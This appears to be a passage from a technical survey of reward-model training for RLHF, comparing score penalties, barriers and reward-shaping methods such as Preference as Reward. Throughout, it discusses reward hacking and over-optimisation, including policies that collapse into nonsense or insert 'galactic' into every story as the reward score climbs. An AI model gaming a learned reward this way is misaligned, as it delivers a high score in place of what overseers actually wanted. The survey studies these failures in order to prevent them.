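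The penalty appears in the appendix as a constant times the average squared score. Dai and colleagues say briefly that it is meant to improve generalisation and make training more stable. They trained three successive versions of their policy, Beaver, and set the coefficient to 0 for the first and 0.01 for the other two. The average is taken over single responses, so 0.01 corresponds to λ = 0.005 in the pair formula. With that λ, an isolated pair would settle at a margin of 3.9 and a predicted preference of 98%.

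They report no experiment that isolates the penalty's effect. The reward model's ranking accuracy was 78.1% in the first round, without the penalty, and 75.7% and 77.3% in the next two. The cost model's accuracy was 74.5%, then 76.1% and 74.2%. It is unclear from these figures whether the penalty helped, because each round had its own test data. From the second round onwards, the prompts included attacks that researchers had written to provoke harmful answers, and the responses came from a policy that had already had safety training.

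In the cost model, zero marks the boundary between safe and unsafe responses. Crowdworkers also labelled each response as safe or unsafe, and the loss includes two extra terms that push the costs of unsafe responses above zero and those of safe responses below it. The labels fix the zero point, so the penalty only has to limit the scale. For a pair with one unsafe and one safe response, the full loss is lowest at costs of about 3.4 and −3.4.

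That scale mattered in the next stage, where Dai and colleagues required the policy's average cost to be −3 or lower in the second and third rounds. The safe response in such a pair would settle close to that value. With a coefficient of 0.1, the two costs would settle at 1.8 and −1.8, and the same limit would be far harder to meet. Changing a magnitude penalty therefore means rechecking every fixed number that later stages compare with the scores.

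*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) later redesigned the cost model but adopted the reward model and its squared penalty unchanged. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used the penalty as a baseline in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, where it did not prevent policy over-optimisation under PPO.

### InternLM2's barrier

A squared penalty discourages large scores gradually and sets no limit. The developers of InternLM2, a family of open language models, wanted a fixed range. The *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024) adds this penalty for each score x:

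−[log(x + 5) + log(5 − x)] = −log(25 − x²)

with a weight of 0.02. The expression goes to infinity as x approaches 5 or −5, and engineers call such a function a logarithmic barrier. Its slope is

2x / (25 − x²)

which is close to 1/(5 − x) near the upper limit. Near zero the barrier behaves like a squared penalty with λ = 0.02/25 = 0.0008. The table compares the slopes of the two, including their weights.

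| Score | Barrier | Squared penalty, λ = 0.0008 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0017 | 0.0016 |
| 2.5 | 0.0053 | 0.0040 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.0064 |
| 4.9 | 0.20 | 0.0078 |
| 4.99 | 2.0 | 0.0080 |

The barrier penalty is very small over most of the range and very large near the edge. But training moves in finite steps, and a large step could push a score past 5, where the formula is undefined, so an implementation needs a rule for that case.

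InternLM2's developers combined the barrier with a focal ranking loss, which gives less weight to pairs that the model already ranks correctly. If P is the predicted probability of the labeller's choice and P is above one half, the loss is

−4(1 − P)² log P

At a margin of 3, the slope of the focal loss is nearly 40 times smaller than that of the Bradley-Terry loss. The focal loss alone still has no finite optimum, but adding even a weak penalty creates one. With the barrier applied to both scores, an isolated pair settles at a margin of about 2.8, or scores of 1.4 and −1.4. With the Bradley-Terry loss and the same barrier, the margin would be about 5.2. In both cases, the scores stay well within the barrier's limits. For ordinary pairs, the focal loss therefore probably does more than the barrier to keep margins small, and the barrier's steep edges matter mainly for outliers and offsets.

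The stated reason for the barrier is that score distributions vary from one reward model to the next, so developers would otherwise have to retune PPO's reward-related settings each time. This mattered for InternLM2, whose developers updated the reward model over three rounds of reinforcement learning. Whenever they found the policy exploiting a flaw, they added 20 to 100 preference pairs that illustrated it, which they report was enough to stop that exploit.

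They needed those patches because a range of −5 to 5 does little by itself to restrain a policy. With their KL coefficient of 0.01, a margin of 1 multiplies the odds between two responses by e^100 in the ideal solution of the KL-penalised objective. PPO never gets near that ideal, but the figure shows how much room the range leaves. The range is also not a true bound, because the barrier acts only on training responses and the head is an ordinary linear layer that can give a new response any score. Kwa and colleagues' guarantees for bounded rewards therefore do not apply.

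The section of the report that introduces the barrier does not compare reward models with and without it. The weight of 0.02 came from preliminary experiments. XTuner's *Reward Model 介绍*, the documentation of a training library that adopted InternLM2's loss, lists RewardBench scores of 80.6, 86.6 and 89.5 for released models of 1.8, 7 and 20 billion parameters. These scores show that a model trained with a barrier can rank well, but not whether it would have ranked better or worse without one.

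*Skywork-Reward* (2024) provides no independent evidence about the barrier. It tried a "focal loss with penalty", which it credits to InternLM2, but its formula contains the focal factor and no barrier.

### Later ways of holding the scale

More recent work has tried to get the missing scale from the labels. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trains reward models on graded comparisons, in which a labeller can mark one response as, for example, slightly or much better than the other. The model learns thresholds that separate the grades. Without a penalty, scores and thresholds can grow together and make the loss arbitrarily low, much as growing margins do with binary labels. To prevent this, the paper penalises the thresholds but not the scores. In its experiments, scores kept growing without the penalty and stayed stable with penalty coefficients of 0.1 and 1.

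Graded preference labels with fixed thresholds can limit the margin between scores because a middle grade bounds it from both sides. A very large margin on a "slightly better" pair predicts the wrong grade and raises the loss. The scale of the scores then depends on the labellers' grades rather than on the coefficient of a squared penalty. However, the labelling task is more demanding, and the top grade itself sets no upper limit on the margin.

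Other methods change only the reward model's output, after training. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists bounded, centred rewards with diminishing returns among current defences, but adds that reshaping a reward fails under sufficiently aggressive optimisation.

### Anchoring zero by pushing scores apart

The penalties so far pull scores towards zero. Yuan, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing LLM Reasoning Generalists with Preference Trees*, fixed the zero point by pushing chosen scores above it and rejected scores below it. Their direct-reward (DR) loss, later a baseline in the BSR experiments, adds two terms to the Bradley-Terry loss:

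loss = −log sigmoid(d) − log sigmoid(r_chosen) − log sigmoid(−r_rejected)

For any given margin, the sum of the two added terms is lowest when s = 0, but they also strengthen the push towards larger margins. At s = 0, the slope with respect to the margin is

−sigmoid(−d) − sigmoid(−d/2)

At a margin of 5 this is 12 times as steep as the Bradley-Terry slope alone, and no finite margin minimises the loss.

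The two aims can conflict. Suppose the chosen response scores 9 and the rejected one −1, so the pair sum is 8. The DR terms barely affect the chosen score (slope 0.0001) but push the rejected score down (slope 0.27), so they remove the offset by widening a margin that is already 10. A squared penalty would mostly lower the chosen score.

Safe RLHF's cost model had already combined the two. For a pair in which the more harmful response is unsafe and the other is safe, the model's loss has exactly the DR form plus a squared penalty. The margin then settles at 6.8, compared with 3.9 for the Bradley-Terry loss with the same penalty.

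Yuan and colleagues arrived at DR while training Eurus, a 7-billion-parameter model, to solve mathematics, coding and logic problems. They tried DPO (the method from *Direct Preference Optimization*), KTO and NCA, which all train the policy directly on preferences. The model's average benchmark score was 46.5 before this training. DPO lowered it to 44.5, while NCA raised it to 48.1 and KTO to 48.8. All three methods widened the margin between correct and incorrect solutions, but the implied reward of the correct solutions fell below zero under DPO and rose under the other two. The methods ranked in the same order by the final value of this reward as by benchmark score.

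Yuan and colleagues suggest that relative scores are enough for general conversation, where many answers to a prompt can be good. But a reasoning problem has few correct answers and vastly more wrong ones, so training a correct solution only to score higher than a wrong one can leave both unlikely. They therefore argue that training should also raise the correct solution's own reward.

This hypothesis is plausible, but it rests on three data points. With the 70-billion-parameter Eurus, NCA did slightly better than KTO (59.0 against 58.4), so the ranking of methods is not stable. The argument also concerns rewards implied by a policy's own probabilities, where a falling reward means that the policy has become less likely to write the solution. A separate reward model's score does not directly measure that likelihood.

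To train the reward model Eurus-RM-7B, Yuan and colleagues applied DR only to their own dataset of correct and incorrect solutions, and used the plain Bradley-Terry loss for general preference data. They then removed each part of the loss in turn. The table's first four columns show accuracy on parts of RewardBench, and the last shows overall results on AutoJ, which measures agreement with human judgements.

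| Training loss | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | AutoJ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both parts | 96.5 | 65.3 | 80.7 | 87.0 | 64.5 |
| Without DR | 96.4 | 59.9 | 79.5 | 77.5 | 65.0 |
| Without Bradley-Terry | 96.8 | 58.5 | 83.8 | 84.2 | 65.6 |

DR raised reasoning accuracy by 9.5 points and hard-chat accuracy by 5.4, with little change in ordinary chat or on AutoJ. Few changes to a reward model's loss have produced gains this large, though Yuan and colleagues report only one figure per setting.

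DR must have changed the order of some responses, because offsets affect neither ranking accuracy nor best-of-n selection, which Yuan and colleagues used to improve another model's solutions. The gain therefore does not show that the zero point matters. One likely explanation for it is that DR trains on each solution separately as right or wrong, so the network keeps learning from pairs whose Bradley-Terry loss is already close to zero. One could test the zero point itself by using a single threshold to accept or reject solutions to different problems.

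DR's usefulness also depends on what the labels mean. In Yuan and colleagues' reasoning data, the chosen solution is correct and the rejected one is wrong, so zero can mark the boundary between them. In ordinary preference data, the rejected response may be good, but DR still pushes its score below zero. Hong and colleagues used ordinary preference data, so DR's poor ranking in their experiments is a good reason to avoid it for general preferences, but it does not contradict the gains on reasoning.

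## Bounding the score after training: Preference as Reward and its rivals

A reward model trained with a penalty can still give a new response an extreme score. Transforming the score just before reinforcement learning limits it for every response. Fu and colleagues compared the common transformations and proposed their own, Preference as Reward (PAR).

### From a raw score to a chance of winning

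PAR needs a reference response, which the starting policy writes to the same prompt. It subtracts the reference's score and passes the difference through a sigmoid:

shaped reward = sigmoid(r − r_ref)

The shaped reward is the Bradley-Terry probability that people would prefer the policy's response to the reference. Suppose the reference scores 1 and three responses score 2, 5 and 20. The last column gives the slope, the rate at which the shaped reward rises with the raw score.

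| Raw score | Minus reference | Shaped reward | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.731 | 0.197 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.982 | 0.018 |
| 20 | 19 | 0.999999994 | 0.000000006 |

Raising the score from 2 to 5 adds 0.25 to the shaped reward, but raising it from 5 to 20 adds only 0.018. This flattening is called saturation. The response that scored 20 still ranks first, but reinforcement learning does little to favour it over the one that scored 5.

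Adding 50 to every score for this prompt doesn't change the rewards, because the reference score also rises by 50. Without the reference, the same offset would put all three scores above 50, where the sigmoid equals 1 to more than 20 decimal places, leaving the policy nothing to learn from. A nonlinear transformation therefore needs a sensible zero point on each prompt, even when the training method would otherwise cancel offsets.

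With several references, PAR subtracts each reference's score from the response's score, applies the sigmoid to each difference, and averages the results. A response that scores 5 against references of 1 and 7 gets (0.982 + 0.119)/2, or 0.55, which estimates how often it would beat a fresh response from the starting policy. Averaging the reference scores first would give 0.73. Fu and colleagues used ten references by default and found that one worked about as well, while a sigmoid with no reference did much worse.

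### The two design principles

Fu and colleagues base PAR on two principles, the first of which is that the reward for reinforcement learning should be bounded. Their argument concerns PPO's critic, which learns to predict rewards by minimising a squared error. Multiplying every reward by 10 multiplies that error by 100, and a single response scoring 20 among scores near 2 can dominate an update. Poor predictions then produce oversized advantages and excessively large policy updates. PAR confines the shaped reward to an interval of length 1, so its variance cannot exceed 1/4. The critic's loss was more stable with PAR than with raw scores.

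Their formal theorem is less useful than this simple argument. It bounds the variance of the return by 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor, assuming that the reward at every token lies between 0 and 1. But only the last token receives the shaped reward, and every token also receives a KL term that can fall outside that range. The appendix sets γ to 1, which makes the bound infinite, and even a γ of 0.999 would give a bound of one million.

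To test the first principle, they capped the raw score at a ceiling such as 5. Lowering the ceiling reduced over-optimisation, as did raising the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1. PAR and the stronger KL penalty reached similar raw scores, but PAR had the higher win rate. This suggests that PAR does more than limit optimisation, though a full sweep of KL coefficients would be better evidence.

The second principle is that the reward should grow quickly at first and then level off gradually. The policy begins as a copy of the model that writes the references, so centred scores start near zero, where the sigmoid is steepest. In the experiments, tanh (an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1) gave higher win rates when applied to centred scores than to raw ones. Fu and colleagues also tried a function that starts slowly instead, sigmoid(3(z − 3)), where z is the centred score. Its slope at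 zero is 0.0004, compared with 0.25 for PAR, and it becomes steep only around z = 3. As they expected, it led to lower win rates early on and over-optimisation later.

These results fit the second principle, but the tanh comparison has another explanation. Offsets vary between prompts, so an uncentred function may start out saturated on some prompts and give the policy almost no training signal there. That would be a problem even if the speed of early growth did not matter.

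According to a second theorem, the sigmoid minimises the variance of the policy gradient among increasing functions that run from 0 to 1 and equal one half at zero. This is false, because sigmoid(z/2) belongs to the same family and stays closer to one half everywhere. The proof measures variance by the mean square of the shaped reward for normally distributed z, which is 0.264 for sigmoid(z/2) and 0.293 for the sigmoid. A flatter function also weakens the learning signal, so sigmoid(z/2) is not necessarily a better choice, but the case for the sigmoid has to rest on the experiments.

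### How much the bound itself guarantees

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, prove that bounding a reward between 0 and B limits the ideal policy's KL divergence from the starting policy to order B/β. This is because the ideal policy does at least as well on the KL-penalised objective as the starting policy, whose KL divergence is zero. Its KL penalty therefore cannot exceed its gain in reward, which is at most B.

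For PAR, B is 1. Fu and colleagues give a KL coefficient of 0.005 in their appendix, so the limit is 200. This is hardly a restriction, since the policy trained on the plain reward model in the BSR experiments had a KL divergence of about 7.5 after its early jump.

Saturation makes a much bigger difference. With the same coefficient, the ideal policy for raw scores multiplies the odds of a response scoring 20 over one scoring 5 by e^3000. PAR with a reference score of 1 multiplies them by about 37. For the response scoring 5 over the one scoring 2, the factor under PAR is still e^50, so PAR strongly rewards improvement where the reward model predicts a substantial gain.

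Wang, Lin and colleagues likewise argue that the shape of the reward within its bounds matters, not just the cap. In their example, a model gives a slanted answer 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time, and the user values these answers at 1 and 2 respectively. With β = 1, training on those values raises the neutral share to only 23%, whereas rewards of 0 and 3 raise it to 69%. More generally, they prove that the best bounded reward gives 0 to answers whose value is below a threshold and B to those above it, where the threshold equals the average value the resulting policy delivers.

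PAR resembles a smoothed version of this step, centred on the reference. But the theorem assumes the learned scores are the user's true values. If some scores are wrong, a step gives the full reward to every overrated response that scores above the threshold, and only B limits the damage.

### The rival transformations

The comparison includes four other transformations. Three of them use statistics of the scores seen so far in training: the mean μ, standard deviation s, minimum and maximum.

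- Running standardisation computes (r − μ)/s.
- Clipping replaces any score below μ − s or above μ + s with the nearer limit.
- Min-max scaling computes (r − minimum)/(maximum − minimum).
- Log-sigmoid centring (LSC) computes log sigmoid(r − r_ref), where r_ref is the estimated 85th percentile of the starting policy's scores on that prompt.

We can compare them using the raw scores 2, 5 and 20 again. Suppose μ is 3, s is 2, the scores so far range from −5 to 20, and the 85th percentile for this prompt is 2. PAR's reference is still 1.

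| Transformation | 2 | 5 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standardisation | −0.50 | 1.00 | 8.50 |
| Clipping | 2.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| Min-max | 0.28 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| LSC | −0.69 | −0.05 | 0.00 |
| PAR | 0.73 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

Standardisation has no bound, and the extreme score stays extreme. Clipping removes the gap between 5 and 20, but its limits rise with μ if the policy learns to write higher-scoring responses. The clipping width is also hard to choose. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023), a study of PPO training, recommends loose clipping because a few trials are seldom enough to find the best bound. Min-max scaling is bounded but linear, so the score of 20 stays far above the ordinary scores and squeezes them together.

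LSC comes from Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*. They start from a goal: the policy should write as the starting policy would if it produced only good responses. Bayes' rule then gives

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) × P(good | x, y)

The ideal solution of the KL-penalised objective multiplies π_ref by e^(reward/β). If β = 1 and the reward is log P(good), this factor is P(good), so the solution is π_ref conditioned on the response being good. If "good" means better than a reference response, the Bradley-Terry model gives P(good) = sigmoid(r − r_ref), and the logarithm of this probability is the LSC reward. Other values of β raise the probability to the power 1/β.

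If two responses would beat the reference with probabilities of 99% and 99.9%, raw scores with β = 1 multiply the policy's starting odds of favouring the second by about ten. LSC and PAR each multiply them by 1.01. The two methods differ on bad responses. At six points below the reference, LSC has a slope of nearly 1 and PAR a slope of 0.002, so LSC gives the policy the strongest incentive to improve on the prompts where it does worst, whereas PAR gives it almost none.

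The logarithm also helps when a developer combines several rewards. Suppose one response has a 90% chance of beating the reference on helpfulness and a 90% chance on harmlessness, while another has a 45% chance on helpfulness and a 99% chance on harmlessness. Their raw scores have the same total. Adding LSC rewards is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, which gives 0.81 for the first response and 0.45 for the second, a factor of 1.8 in favour of the balanced response. This assumes that people judge the two qualities independently once they have seen the response.

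Wang and colleagues tested LSC with PPO on a small PaLM 2 model, using 220-million-parameter reward models and a range of KL coefficients. LSC beat raw scores at every KL divergence they compared, and the policy less often produced lists or advice to consult a professional. Centring alone did not change the results, and the log-sigmoid alone made them worse. Centring helps here by putting the bend of the log-sigmoid curve in a useful place on each prompt.

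### The PPO comparison

For their main comparison, Fu and colleagues trained Gemma2-2B on UltraFeedback with PPO, using a reward model with a ranking accuracy of about 70%. Besides the score transformations, they tested three changes to the reward model itself. WARM averages the weights of five reward models trained with different seeds and learning rates. ODIN learns response length in a separate output, which it discards before reinforcement learning. The third uses the squared penalty from Safe RLHF.

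DeepSeek-V3 compared each policy's AlpacaEval 2.0 answers with those of the starting model, so a win rate of 50% means no improvement. It also graded answers to MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations. The table shows results after one full pass over the prompts.

| Method | Length-controlled win rate | Average length | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50.00% | 899 | 4.56 |
| Unshaped reward | 0.10% | 2,008 | 1.93 |
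| Squared penalty | 0.00% | 1,868 | 1.45 |
| ODIN | 0.00% | 3,672 | 1.36 |
| Standardisation | 0.03% | 3,183 | 1.51 |
| Clipping | 0.00% | 3,096 | 1.26 |
| LSC | 47.56% | 1,556 | 4.82 |
| WARM | 60.67% | 1,073 | 4.73 |
| Min-max | 66.98% | 1,159 | 4.88 |
| PAR | 70.81% | 1,207 | 5.06 |

Five of the nine trained policies collapsed completely. When a user asked for slides on chip design in aerospace, the policy trained on unshaped rewards answered with ornate nonsense about "enchanting architectural mosaics". In the runs with unshaped, standardised, clipped or LSC rewards, win rates began to fall once the raw score passed about 6. The policies trained with PAR and with min-max scaling stayed below that score.

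PAR's lead over min-max scaling is less certain than its lead over the failed methods. The abstract claims a lead of at least 5 percentage points over every competitor, but the table shows 3.8 points on the length-controlled win rate and 4.4 on the ordinary one. With 805 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 1.6 points, not counting variation between training runs. The differences were clearer after a second pass over the prompts, when min-max scaling and WARM deteriorated while PAR's win rate held steady.

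The collapse also depends on when training stops. Fu and colleagues evaluated each run's best checkpoint as well, chosen by win rate on their test set.

| Method | Final checkpoint | Best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Unshaped reward | 0.10% | 70.48% |
| Squared penalty | 0.00% | 69.44% |
| Clipping | 0.00% | 70.55% |
| LSC | 47.56% | 72.24% |
| Min-max | 66.98% | 68.95% |
| PAR | 70.81% | 69.43% |

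All the methods performed about equally well at their best checkpoints. PAR's "best" checkpoint scored slightly below its final one, so differences of a point or two mean little. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that PAR does not raise peak performance. Its benefit is keeping the policy near its peak, which matters most when too few responses can be judged during training to know when to stop.

LSC's best checkpoint had the highest win rate, which helps reconcile its poor final result with its earlier success. Wang and colleagues compared policies at similar KL divergences, whereas the final checkpoints in the PPO comparison had moved as far as one fixed coefficient allowed. LSC also saturates later than PAR. If the starting policy's scores have a standard deviation of 2, their 85th percentile is about 2.1 above the mean. For a response 4 points above the mean, LSC then has a slope of 0.13,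 about seven times that of PAR with a single average reference. This later saturation probably explains why LSC pushed the policy past the threshold and PAR did not.

Clipping failed even though it limits every reward, so a bound alone was not enough here. However, its limits moved with the policy's scores, and the fixed ceilings did help. Clipping also allows rewards to vary over two standard deviations of the raw scores, while PAR and min-max scaling compress them into an interval of length 1, which acts like a stronger KL penalty. Part of min-max scaling's success may come from this compression alone.

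Fu and colleagues tested the squared penalty with only one coefficient, which was 0.005 on the square of each score, according to the appendix. This is the same effective strength as in the later rounds of Safe RLHF. A larger coefficient might have delayed the collapse, and perhaps reduced ranking accuracy. Fu and colleagues also did not apply PAR to the scores of a penalised reward model, although the two methods are compatible.

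They did not include BSR or the pair-sum penalty either. With a strong pair-sum penalty on the reward model, developers might be able to use sigmoid(r) without a reference, because zero would already mark a middling response on each prompt. BSR at its usual settings is probably too weak for this.

PAR also held up in two of three other combinations of model and dataset. In the third, Llama3-8B on the HH-RLHF dialogue data, its win rate stayed above 60% from step 10,000 to step 30,000 and then fell. Fu and colleagues suspect that the sigmoid approached its upper bound at the wrong rate, and they have no rule for choosing that rate or the bound.

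### A smaller effect under GRPO

Standardisation and min-max scaling are linear, so they cancel out when GRPO normalises the scores in each group. Preference as Reward (PAR) does not cancel out, but in Fu and colleagues' experiments it only slightly outperformed GRPO without reward shaping.

The effect is small because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose three responses score 6, 7 and 8 points above the reference. PAR compresses these scores to 0.9975, 0.9991 and 0.9997, but dividing by their small standard deviation spreads them out again. The advantages are −1.37, 0.36 and 1.00, compared with −1.22, 0 and 1.22 for the raw scores. Saturation within a group therefore has little effect on the size of the update.

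PAR also improved results in an independent test. *GEOALIGN* (Zhou, Ling and colleagues, 2026) used it as a baseline while training Qwen3 models with GRPO. On HH-RLHF, with another language model scoring from 0 to 1, PAR raised the score from 0.835 to 0.849 for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and from 0.867 to 0.876 for the 4-billion-parameter one. A method that filters the sampled responses did slightly better than PAR at both sizes.

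They also tried mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. With the smaller model, PAR scored 39.3 and plain GRPO scored 39.8. With the larger model, the scores were 55.0 and 54.8. Any increasing transformation of two values is linear, so standard GRPO should compute the same advantages with or without PAR. The differences are probably noise, so they give a rough idea of how much two runs can differ.

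*GOPO* (2026) discards the size of scores and trains on each response's rank within its group, so scores of 2, 5 and 20 have the same effect as 2, 5 and 5.1. In a test with Qwen3-4B, GOPO matched GRPO's final reward by step 175, and its answers at that step beat the final GRPO policy's in 52% of comparisons. Ranking protects against extreme scores, but a trivial lead counts as much as a large one.

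When the win rate fell late in GRPO training, the raw score fell too, so Fu and colleagues saw no over-optimisation. This does not hold generally. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model with a variant of GRPO that subtracts the group average but does not divide by the standard deviation. The reward model's score kept rising while results on a creative-writing benchmark fell from a peak of 58.9 to 54.8, and by the end almost every story contained the word "galactic".

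Their remedy, Dynalize, has a language model look for habits that the reward model seems to favour, then deducts 0.5 from a response's score for each habit it shows. The final creative-writing result rose to 60.5. They did not test PAR. Dynalize's deductions can move a better story ahead of a "galactic" one, whereas PAR, with the same references, can shrink the galactic story's lead but never reverse the order.

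## Other explanations of unstable scores: representation distance, hidden states and priors

Correcting a wrong ranking usually requires changing the reward model's training, and centring is one possible change. Other researchers attribute unreliable scores to unequal influence among training pairs, to damage that preference training does to the backbone, or to the features that make up the score.

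### Weak updates from similar responses

With a linear head, the margin is d = w · (h_c − h_r), so its slope with respect to w is h_c − h_r. Multiplying this by the Bradley-Terry loss's slope with respect to d gives the gradient for w, which has length

(1 − sigmoid(d)) × |h_c − h_r|

The first factor is the prediction error, the probability that the model assigns to the wrong answer. The second is the representation distance, the distance between the two responses in the network's representation. Xie and colleagues argue that only the first should determine how much a pair changes the network.

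Suppose the model misranks two pairs, each with a margin of −1 and so an error of 0.73. If the hidden states are 10 apart in one pair and 1 apart in the other, the gradients have lengths 7.3 and 0.73. Even a correctly ranked pair with a margin of 2 and a distance of 10 has a gradient of length 1.2, so it moves w further than the misranked pair with a distance of 1.

For the backbone, Xie and colleagues derive only an upper bound that grows with distance, and they must assume that nearby hidden states respond similarly to weight changes. Their measurements support the link, since gradients grew with distance among pairs with nearly equal error. The correlation between distance and the margin's sensitivity to all the network's weights was 0.93 for Gemma 2B, and for Llama 3.2 3B it was 0.68 at the start of training and 0.93 a little later.

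Distance matters most when a small detail decides which response is right. One RewardBench pair consists of two Go programs for finding the largest prime factor of n. They are identical except that the correct one checks whether the candidate factor j is prime, while the wrong one checks n. Reasoning has the smallest distances and gradients of RewardBench's four categories.

### Rescaling each pair

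Xie and colleagues' remedy, NormBT, changes the weight of each pair in the loss:

1. Compute the distance |h_c − h_r|, which needs no extra pass through the network.
2. Divide μ, a running average of recent distances, by this distance to get the pair's weight.
3. Multiply the pair's Bradley-Terry loss by the weight, treating the weight as a fixed number when computing gradients.
4. After each batch, replace μ with 0.9μ plus 0.1 times the batch's average distance.

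With μ = 5, the two misranked pairs above get weights of 0.5 and 5, which gives both head gradients a length of 3.7. The far pair is still easier to correct, because one gradient step on w changes a pair's margin in proportion to the gradient's length times the distance. The far pair's margin moves 100 times as much as the close pair's under the plain loss and 10 times as much under NormBT.

The table shows ranking accuracy on RewardBench after training on 80,000 pairs.

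| Model and training data | Reasoning, plain loss | Reasoning, NormBT | Average, plain loss | Average, NormBT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, Unified-Feedback | 75.4% | 80.7% | 72.2% | 73.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Unified-Feedback | 71.7% | 76.9% | 74.7% | 77.0% |
| Gemma 2B, Skywork | 77.5% | 80.7% | 78.6% | 80.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Skywork | 67.1% | 74.6% | 80.3% | 81.5% |

(For the second row, Xie and colleagues print a plain-loss average of 75.2%, but their four category scores average 74.7%.)

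NormBT's gain is concentrated where the theory predicts. In a repeat with five seeds and 40,000 pairs, reasoning accuracy rose by 5.2 points, with an error of 2.1, and no other category changed by much more than half a point. On RewardBench pairs where the two models disagreed, NormBT's advantage was largest at small representation distances. Label smoothing and two losses that use the gap between the responses' ratings did worse than NormBT on both base models.

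Results elsewhere are more mixed. On RM-Bench, accuracy rose by 3.0 points on hard pairs and 1.1 on normal pairs, but fell by 0.8 on easy ones. The rise on normal pairs, where style doesn't help, suggests that the model got better at recognising quality. But accuracy on RM-Bench's code pairs stayed at 50%, which is surprising for a method whose best examples are pairs of programs. In best-of-n with up to 402 responses, NormBT selected responses with higher gold scores than the plain loss did. Xie and colleagues did not train a policy by reinforcement learning.

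The main risk of NormBT is that it amplifies label noise. Two responses can be close because they differ in one decisive detail or because they are near-duplicates with an arbitrary label, and NormBT raises the weight of both kinds of pair. Xie and colleagues used datasets with few near-ties, so NormBT could do worse on data with more of them.

The representation-distance explanation differs from the hidden-state-norm explanation behind BSR, because two hidden states with large norms can still be close together. Two states with a norm of 10 are about 14 apart if they are at right angles, but can be only 1 apart if they point in nearly the same direction. One could test the two explanations by grouping pairs by distance, then comparing pairs with equal and unequal norms within each group. If norms cause the errors, pairs with unequal norms should do worse, especially on unfamiliar kinds of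 response. If distance causes them, close pairs should lag behind distant ones even on the training data.

Xie and colleagues compared NormBT directly with BSR, a centring penalty. With Gemma 2B, BSR slightly lowered accuracy on reasoning pairs, and NormBT scored 6.3 points higher than BSR. Layer normalisation, which evens out the scale of the hidden states before they reach the head, lowered reasoning accuracy to 73.2%. These results suggest that representation distance, rather than hidden-state norms, explains errors on closely matched pairs. NormBT does not limit offsets or margins, because it only changes each pair's weight in the Bradley-Terry loss.

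### A text-generation loss on the shared hidden states

Because a new reward head usually starts with random weights, the first steps of training move the hidden states along a random direction w, which can overwrite useful features from pretraining. Earlier research on image classifiers found that this distortion hurts performance on unfamiliar data. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, looked for the same effect in reward models.

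They found some evidence of it when data were scarce. With 8,000 training pairs, ordinary fine-tuning scored 65.1% on HHH-Alignment, a set of comparisons about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, while a model with a frozen backbone scored 68.8%. On human judgements of MT-Bench answers, the two did equally well. With 400,000 pairs, ordinary fine-tuning was 7 points ahead on HHH-Alignment, so freezing the backbone is a poor remedy when there is plenty of data.

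Their method, the Generalizable Reward Model (GRM), trains the whole network but keeps the language-model head, the layer that predicts the next token. Both heads use the same hidden states, and the loss is

(1 − α) × Bradley-Terry loss + α × text loss

The version they recommend uses only the chosen response:

text loss = −log sigmoid(0.1 × log π(y_chosen | x))

where π is the probability that the language-model head gives to the response. If an update widens the margin but makes the hidden states worse for predicting text, the text loss rises. Training therefore favours changes that suit both heads, and the backbone can still adapt to preferences. For a long response, log π might be −200, which gives a text loss of 20. At such values the formula is practically 0.1 times the ordinary text-prediction loss. As one would then expect, the ordinary loss with α = 0.001 worked about as well as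 this one with α = 0.01.

The table shows ranking accuracy for Gemma 2B. The training pairs came from Unified-Feedback, so the last two columns test generalisation to other kinds of data.

| Training | Unified-Feedback | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain loss, 40,000 pairs | 68.8% | 70.3% | 69.1% |
| GRM, 40,000 pairs | 71.5% | 78.7% | 73.0% |
| Plain loss, 400,000 pairs | 72.1% | 73.4% | 71.2% |
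| GRM, 400,000 pairs | 73.2% | 79.8% | 73.4% |

The extra layer in GRM's reward head does not explain its whole gain over the plain model. With 400,000 pairs, a GRM with an ordinary linear head still raised average RewardBench accuracy from 68.2% to 71.5%. In best-of-n with 7-billion-parameter reward models, the gold score reached about 1.5 with GRM and 0.5 with the plain loss. Under PPO with no KL penalty, the gold score fell early in training for the plain models and rose for GRM.

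Later comparisons are less favourable to GRM. In *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on Skywork data and optimised against them on Unified-Feedback prompts. With Gemma 2B, GRM's gold score rose under PPO but fell in best-of-n as n increased. With the larger Mistral 7B, it did not clearly decline. They also report that GRM's training is unstable and sensitive to α because scoring and text generation are conflicting objectives. Their own method trains a second head on ratings of attributes such as correctness and verbosity. It averaged 71.0% on RewardBench, against 69.5% for the best GRM variant trained on the same 40,000 pairs, but it also used about 20,000 rated responses.

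Distortion changes the content of the hidden states and can occur even if their norms stay the same. Training the head first on a frozen backbone should prevent much of the damage if a randomly initialised head causes it, but little if growing norms are the cause, because Bradley-Terry training would still lengthen the hidden states afterwards.

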